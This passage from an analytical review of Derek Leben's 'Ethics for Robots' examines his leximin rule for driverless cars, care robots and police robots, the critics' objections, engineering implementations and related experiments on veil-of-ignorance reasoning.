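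Jesse Kirkpatrick objected in Slate that a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists would hit the one wearing a helmet, who is more likely to survive, and so penalise riders for being careful. Leben answers that nobody would stop wearing a helmet for this reason, because such dilemmas are extremely rare compared with ordinary crashes. That deals with the worry about incentives. On fairness, he says the program does not "target" anyone, since it is designed only to raise the lowest chance of survival. But the rider can reasonably complain that the car hit them because they wore a helmet, whatever the program's purpose.

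Engineers often tell Leben that these dilemmas are too rare to matter. Google's driverless cars had driven 1.4 million miles with only one minor collision and no such dilemmas. He replies that American drivers cover about 3 trillion miles a year and have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so Google's record was far too short to show that its cars were as safe. Even cars ten times safer than human drivers would have about 3,000 fatal crashes a year over the same distance.

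Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, has now passed 100 million driverless miles and has found that its cars have fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Human drivers would have only about one fatal crash over 100 million miles, so a record of roughly that length is still short for comparing death rates. Crash rates also do not show how often a car has to choose whom to hit.

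Leben's better reply is that any system that avoids collisions has to rank them, no matter how rare dilemmas are. If it treats every obstacle as equally bad, it ranks hitting a person as no worse than hitting a traffic cone. Cars also constantly make small choices, such as whether to drive slightly closer to a wall or to a bus, and the effects add up over billions of trips.

Leben suggests guiding such choices by treating the road as a rubber sheet. The destination is a dip that draws the car in, and each obstacle is a hill whose height represents the risk to the person a collision would hurt most. The car rolls downhill and steers furthest from the worst outcomes. Leben admits that a strong enough pull from the destination could carry the car over a hill. This is a serious fault, because a passenger's hurry could then outweigh someone else's safety.

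### What engineers have built

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a working planner that deals with this problem. It generates many possible paths and sets aside those that exceed a maximum acceptable risk. From the rest, it picks the path with the best combined score for risk, travel time and comfort. If no path is acceptable, it compares them by risk alone.

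The planner calculates risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. It estimates harm from American crash records, based mainly on how much the impact changes each party's speed. For example, if a 1,500-kilogram car hits a stationary 75-kilogram pedestrian at 10 metres per second, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 9.5 metres per second and the car's by about 0.5. Geisslinger and colleagues leave out age and other personal characteristics, although Leben would allow them.

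Maximin is one of several terms that the planner adds together to get its risk cost. The maximin term is the greatest harm that anyone might suffer, however unlikely. The others are the average risk, the inequality between people's risks, and a reduction for people who caused the danger, for instance by breaking traffic rules. A large enough fall in average risk can therefore outweigh a worse result for the worst-off person, which leximin never permits.

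Geisslinger and colleagues ran the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, alongside a selfish planner that minimised only its own car's risk and a standard one that ignored risk. They compared the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. Other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, faced much lower risks under the ethical planner than under the selfish one, while the car's own risk was similar. However, in the simulated accidents, these two planners caused similar harm to other road users, which the team attributes to the small number of accidents and to errors in the risk model. The team gave all the principles equal weight and did not test maximin separately, so the results cannot show what maximin contributed. The researchers also left out responsibility, because the simulated road users did not react to the car.

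*Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023) gives maximin a larger role but reports no tests. The car it describes drives normally until it predicts that every action will end in a collision. It can then follow one of several rules, including one based on Rawls that minimises the largest expected harm to anyone while keeping everyone else's below a danger threshold. Unlike Leben's rule, this one requires the car to keep obeying the traffic code and not to endanger people who had no part in the situation, for instance by driving onto the pavement. Leximin would send the car onto the pavement whenever a bystander stood to lose less than the people on the road.

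In another respect, Evans and colleagues are more permissive than Leben. They weight each road user by what the public finds acceptable, and the weight may depend on age group or gender. Both teams cite Rawls but not Leben. Their work shows that engineers can turn a concern for the worst-off into code, but neither team has tested leximin itself.

### Medical robots

A care robot usually has time to ask the patient, so consent matters more in medicine than on the road. Leben discusses Mary Northern, a 72-year-old woman in Tennessee who had gangrene in both feet and refused amputation. She seemed competent in other respects but denied how ill she was. Leben says a robot should treat patients as incompetent only if they are unconscious or otherwise unable to respond. If Northern told it not to call an ambulance, it would have to do nothing.

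This is hard to reconcile with chapter 5, where the engine checks what people understand and sets a higher standard when they have more to lose. Northern stood to lose her life, and what she understood was in question. Leben calls respecting her refusal the safe strategy, and therefore the maximin one, but on his default values maximin would favour the operation. Respecting a mistaken refusal could lead to her death, which is worse on those values than the worst result of overriding a competent refusal, that she survives without her feet and against her will.

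When several people need rescue, leximin gives different priorities depending on what each stands to lose. These are Leben's four cases:

| | Losses if A goes first | Losses if B goes first | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One person in each group** | B: 99 | A: 99 | random |
| **One in A, two in B** | B: 99 each | A: 99 | B |
| **One sick in A, two healthy in B who can wait** | B: 50 each | A: 80 | A |
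| **One sick in A, two healthy in B who cannot wait** | B: 99 each | A: 30 | B |

The last case shows how far the rule can depart from a concern for the worst-off. The sick person comes second because poor health leaves them only 30 units to lose. Leben accepts that the engine would let any number of such patients die to save one healthy person who would lose 99.

Leben compares this with Memorial Medical Center in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, where staff first evacuated the sickest patients and later put them last. Leximin would justify that change if the emergency was severe enough, but it would not justify killing patients without their consent, as some staff were accused of doing.

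These results also depend on what counts as part of the prior state. Leben treats a seriously ill patient as having little to lose, but he treats people in a burning building as healthy, even though they will soon die without help. A program would need a rule for which dangers to include, and he does not supply one.

### Police robots and weapons

In chapter 8, a police robot sees a robber attacking someone. If it does nothing, the victim loses 70. If it restrains the attacker, he loses 10, and if it kills him, he loses 99. Leximin selects restraint. Leben says force should prevent harm rather than repay it, and should leave the attacker no worse off than the victim would have been. (The chapter's summary says that his theory favours retribution, but the chapter argues for deterrence.)

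The rule gives stranger answers when restraint is impossible. The robot would have to let the attack continue, because the victim's loss of 70 is smaller than the attacker's loss of 99. If the attacker was about to kill the victim, the losses would be equal and the robot would choose at random. With two attackers and one victim, it would spare the attackers. Leben could include the people the attackers might hurt later, but an attacker's life would still count for as much as a victim's. Leximin compares only the size of the losses and ignores who defected first, which both Tit-for-Tat and ordinary judgments about self-defence take into account.

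In war too, a strike must save more people than it kills. Leben calls it a "strange quirk" that enemy fighters count among the dead. He cites US government figures that drone strikes under President Obama killed 117 civilians and between 2,803 and 3,022 combatants. If everyone's loss was equal, the strikes were justified only if they prevented more deaths than the 2,920 to 3,139 they caused and there was no less harmful way to do so.

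Leben has doubts about fully autonomous weapons, partly because someone could hack or disable the ethics engine. He prefers systems in which a person still decides to attack, but the weapon will not fire unless it identifies the target as an active threat, such as a soldier holding a gun. He argues that such a device would have stopped Robert Bales, an American soldier who murdered 16 Afghan civilians in 2012. The device would not need leximin, because it would only have to recognise a threat, not weigh one person's loss against another's.

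## What have reviewers and critics said?

*Ethics for Robots* seems to have attracted few reviews, if any, in philosophy and technology journals, but podcasters took more interest. Byford (2018), in *23. How to design a moral algorithm with Derek Leben*, counted the original position among his favourite thought experiments, though Leben denies in chapter 4 that it is one. He compares it to how Leonhard Euler reduced Königsberg to points and lines to prove that nobody could cross each of its seven bridges exactly once. The physicist Sean Carroll also interviewed Leben, in Mindscape's *Episode 30*.

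Most of the detailed criticism concerns the 2017 article on driverless cars, not the book. Philosophical Disquisitions praised the article's algorithm as practicable because a car could estimate survival chances from accident records and update them quickly. It also welcomed an alternative to the utilitarian and duty-based rules that the debate had mostly focused on. It found it counterintuitive that the algorithm would hit four pedestrians to spare one passenger, but thought Leben had a sensible reply, which is that any rule a machine follows consistently will sometimes conflict with intuition. That reply is fair, but it gives no reason to prefer this rule to another with different counterintuitive results.

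### Keeling's arguments

Geoff Keeling, a philosopher then at the University of Bristol, made the most direct attack on the article in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017). He questions whether Leben's car distributes the right thing. Rawls's parties divide primary goods, and survival is plausibly one of them. The car divides chances of survival, which are not obviously primary goods, since a person either survives a crash or dies. If one action leaves someone a 5 percent chance of survival and another leaves a 1 percent chance, the worst possible outcome of both is a death. Maximin can distinguish between the two actions only if it compares the chances themselves.

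Keeling also uses the Archimedean property, a condition in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice under risk. Suppose you would rather go to a concert than stay at home, and rather stay at home than die. The property requires you to choose the concert if the risk of death is small enough. Most people accept such a risk whenever they cross town. Someone who looked only at the worst possible result would stay at home however small the risk.

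Leben could answer that the property applies to people who know the chances, and that the thick veil hides them. But the veil hides only your chance of being the passenger or a pedestrian, not the chance of survival in each position, which the algorithm uses. His parties therefore prefer a 5 percent chance of living to a 1 percent chance, but refuse to gamble on which person they are. He needs the veil to justify treating the two kinds of chance differently, and he already agrees with Harsanyi that self-interested people who know the odds should maximize expected value.

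Keeling also observed that leximin, given full information about survival chances, would save the larger group in cases where the 2017 algorithm chose at random. Leben adopted leximin in the book, so he no longer has to defend the random choice. The change does not answer the other two arguments, which apply equally to leximin.

In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) defends the study of dilemmas, as Leben does, against the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, who doubts that cars will face them. Himmelreich argues that a car moving slowly enough to choose will rarely be in a dilemma, and that one moving fast enough to be in a dilemma will have too little control to choose. Keeling answers that imaginary cases can still be informative. The ideal gas law describes particles that take up no space, which no real gas has, but it predicts a good deal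 about real gases. Simplified collisions can likewise show which features of an action matter morally. This is a better reply to sceptical engineers than Leben's figures on fatal crashes, because it works even if no car ever faces a dilemma.

Keeling's examples, however, raise a problem for leximin. In one, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If the car brakes, the motorcycle will kill the pedestrians. If the car accelerates into the motorcyclist, he will die and the pedestrians will be unharmed. Keeling thinks the car is permitted to brake, because killing someone is different from letting others die. He aims the example at people who think a car should minimise harm, but it also applies to Leben. Suppose the motorcyclist would survive if the car braked, and each death is a loss of 99. With two or more pedestrians, leximin requires the car to ram him. Under the 2017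 rule, the choice would have been random, so in this case the revision moves Leben further from Keeling's view.

Leben says in chapter 4 that his theory should reflect the importance people attach to harm that an agent *causes*, so he measures changes from the prior state. But this measure doesn't capture who caused the harm, because the pedestrians lose 99 each whether the car hits them or merely fails to stop the motorcycle.

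Another of Keeling's cases is the familiar one of a surgeon who could kill one patient and use the organs to save five. Leximin forbids this if the five are already so ill that they have only, say, 30 units each to lose. But if they were healthy until someone poisoned them an hour ago, and the engine still counts them as healthy, as it does the people in Leben's burning building, then each stands to lose 99 units and leximin requires the surgeon to kill. The way a programmer describes the prior state therefore determines whether the rule permits what most people would call murder.

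### One loss of 99 or five losses of 98

Under leximin, the number of people harmed matters only when their losses are equal, so a tiny difference in loss can reverse the decision. Suppose a car has two paths, one that harms a single person and another that harms five.

| | Loss to the one | Loss to each of the five | Total loss to the five | Leximin harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal losses** | 99 | 99 | 495 | the one |
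| **Near-tie** | 99 | 98 | 490 | the five |

If a unit is one percentage point of survival, harming the five in the near-tie means 4.9 expected deaths, compared with 0.99 for harming the one. Nearly four more people die, on average, to keep the worst-off person's risk one point lower. The result would be the same with five thousand people in place of the five. A car's survival estimates will also seldom be accurate to one point, so an error could decide which group it hits. Philosophical Disquisitions described a similar sensitivity in the 2017 algorithm. Swapping the 5 and 1 percent survival chances in its example reverses the algorithm's choice, although a utilitarian car would swerve in both versions.

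In a note to chapter 5, Leben borrows an argument from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon to defend how leximin treats equal losses. Suppose one person will die on either path, and then a second person appears on one of them. If the car still chooses at random, the second person can complain that their life made no difference to the decision. But four of the five people in the near-tie can make the same complaint, since leximin would have made the same choice if only one person had stood to lose 98. Leben would have to reply that none of them has as strong a claim as the person who stands to lose 99. That reply is consistent with his theory, but it lets a one-unit difference in loss outweigh the near-certain deaths of four additional people.

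An engineer might try to repair the rule by treating losses as equal when they differ by less than 5 units, and then harming the smaller number of people. This can make the program's choices circular. Suppose it can harm one person who loses 99, two who lose 96 each, or three who lose 93 each. It would harm the one rather than the two, because 99 and 96 count as equal, and the two rather than the three for the same reason. But it would harm the three rather than the one, because 99 and 93 differ by more than 5. Rounding every loss to the nearest ten would prevent the circularity, but the sudden reversal would still occur at a different point, because 95 would count as 100 and 94 as 90.

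The near-tie also raises a doubt about cooperation. If people who share the roads are equally likely, over their lives, to be any of the six, each loses about 82 units on average in each such case under a policy of harming the five (490 divided by 6), but only 16.5 under a policy of harming the one. Everyone expects to do better under the second policy, and Leben's test for moral theories favours improvements that benefit everyone. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued along these lines in *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting* (2017). They say each buyer wants a car that puts its own passenger first, but everyone is less safe when all cars do so, so self-interested people should accept a law that makes cars minimise harm.

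Leben can't answer just by pointing to the thick veil, because the equal chances in this example come from traffic and not from the original position. He could reply that real chances are unequal, since someone who never drives is more likely to be the pedestrian and might do worse under a rule that favours full cars.

### Should one moral theory govern everyone's cars?

A different criticism would apply even if Leben had chosen the best theory. In *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason*, Brändle and Schmidt (2021) argue that a liberal democracy has to regulate driverless cars because they put people's lives at risk. Citizens of such a democracy hold many reasonable but incompatible religions and philosophies. A legitimate regulation must be acceptable to all of these citizens, so it cannot rest on only one of their doctrines. Brändle and Schmidt cite Leben's article among the proposals that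 often rest on only one. They take the objection from Rawls himself, whose later book *Political Liberalism* starts from this disagreement among citizens.

Brändle and Schmidt propose a position between Himmelreich's and Keeling's. Himmelreich regards how to program cars as a political problem that calls for compromise, not a moral one. Keeling replies that people can agree on an immoral rule, and that its popularity would not make it right. Brändle and Schmidt would start with moral commitments that reasonable citizens already share and develop them into the most plausible system they can. In their view, a rule for cars is justified if it belongs to that system.

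The objection is more serious for the book than for the article. Kantians would reject the book's claim that no moral command is categorical, and many religious people would reject its account of what morality is for. Neither group could be expected to accept a traffic law justified by those claims.

Leben can point out in reply that his restriction to primary goods is close to what Brändle and Schmidt ask for. He could also say that somebody will choose a rule in any case. In 2016 a Mercedes-Benz manager said the company's cars should "save the one in the car", although *Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas* finds too little evidence that people would buy cars that put their passengers first. Leben also warns in his introduction against making robots a "sampler platter" of moral principles. He compares such a robot to Plato's "democratic man", whose competing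 desires push him about because no general rule governs them.

The first of these replies is the best, but it doesn't establish leximin. People of every faith want to survive a crash but can still disagree about whether to save one person or five. The need for some rule also doesn't justify choosing leximin. Leben would do better to offer leximin to legislators as one candidate and defend it with premises that most of them accept, such as the equal worth of every person.

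German law can forbid what leximin requires. *Coping with Moral Dilemmas in German Criminal Law Theory and Justice* considers the driver of a full school bus who can avoid a crash that would kill every passenger only by running over a pedestrian on the pavement. Leximin would direct the bus onto the pavement if everyone stood to lose the same amount. Under German law, running over the pedestrian would be unlawful however many lives it saved, though a court might excuse the driver. The excuse takes account of the conflict a person faces in an emergency, and it is hard to see how it could cover a programmer who chose the rule in advance.

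Some researchers would rather combine moral views than pick one. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) describes methods for aggregating the preferences of a whole society, and presents Leben's algorithm as an alternative based on what rational people would agree to behind the veil of ignorance. The planner in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) applies several moral theories at once. Its test case concerns Hal, who has lost his insulin and could take Carla's. The theories include Hal's egoism, altruism towards Carla, an absolute ban on stealing, and a rule that allows stealing with compensation. The planner scores how unacceptable a plan is, and a score above zero indicates a dilemma. Adding moral considerations generally made the planner slower. In one configuration of this small example, it had to examine 271 of the 286 possible combinations of state and time.

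*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024), which discusses Leben's theory, argues that a machine cannot count as moral if it deliberates so long that it almost always ends up doing nothing. Leximin itself is quick, since it only compares lists of numbers. Predicting the results of each action takes longer, so the engine has to limit how far ahead it looks, and Leben's theory does not specify that limit. In his own example of a decision with several stages, the limit changes the choice. If the engine looks one step ahead, it chooses the second action, because the worst result is 5 instead of 4. If it looks two steps ahead, it chooses the first, because every path through the second includes a loss of at least 8.

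### What people choose behind a veil

Psychologists have tested what people choose when they imagine themselves behind a veil of ignorance. In *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (2019), Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman reported seven experiments with 6,261 participants. In one dilemma, pushing a man off a footbridge would save five others from a trolley. Some participants first considered what they would want if they were equally likely to be any of the six people, and so had a five-in-six chance of being saved if the man were pushed. When they then judged the ordinary version of the dilemma, they favoured the greater good more often than participants who had not done the exercise. The same happened with a medical dilemma, a real donation to charity and a policy for driverless cars.

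Laura Weidinger and colleagues seem to have found the reverse in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023). In five studies, 2,508 participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help members of a group. In one version, the players harvested trees from fields of unequal richness, and the assistant could either increase the group's total or help whoever had the worst field. Participants who did not know their own position chose to help the worst-off more often than those who did. They also mentioned fairness more often when explaining their choice, and their attitudes to risk did not adequately explain that choice.

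The two results are compatible, because the choices were different. Huang and her colleagues told people the odds, as Harsanyi would, and asked them to weigh a few lives against many. Weidinger's participants divided help among people with unequal starting points, and someone could favour the poorest player there without accepting leximin, just by giving extra weight to people who have less. In earlier experiments, the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer offered more options. They asked groups of five students to agree on a principle for distributing income before learning what each would earn. Most groups chose to maximize average income while guaranteeing a minimum, and hardly any chose Rawls's difference principle.

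None of this directly refutes or confirms Leben's claim, which concerns what people *should* choose when they have no probabilities. He also rejects ordinary judgments as a standard for machines, so he could treat a majority preference for the greater good as another bias. But then he can't count Weidinger's result in his favour. That result would fit his argument poorly anyway, because her participants appealed to fairness, whereas he derives maximin from self-interest.

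### Later work by Leben and others

Leben's 2025 book from MIT Press, *AI Fairness: Designing Equal Opportunity Algorithms*, turns from robots to programs that help decide who gets a job or a loan. It draws on fair equality of opportunity, a part of Rawls's theory that the earlier book left aside. A rule of equality can conflict with maximin. Suppose one hiring program judges 90 percent of men and 80 percent of women correctly, while another judges 78 percent of each correctly. A rule requiring equal accuracy would select the second program, but maximin would select the first, because its 80 percent accuracy for women is still higher than the second program's accuracy for either group.

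Other writers have kept the contractualist idea without Leben's formula. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* applies Rawls to the development and deployment of AI systems, and cites Keeling among those who have challenged attempts to embed Rawls's ethics in algorithms. In *Resource-Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), Sydney Levine, Matija Franklin and colleagues propose that AI systems should act on agreements that people with different values would endorse under the right conditions. Working out such an agreement for every decision would take a lot of time and effort, so they want systems to approximate it with shortcuts, trading accuracy against effort. They take the problem of speed more seriously than Leben does. They also give up his guarantee that anyone can trace a decision back to one fixed rule, since an observer would need to know which shortcut the system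 used and why it was good enough.
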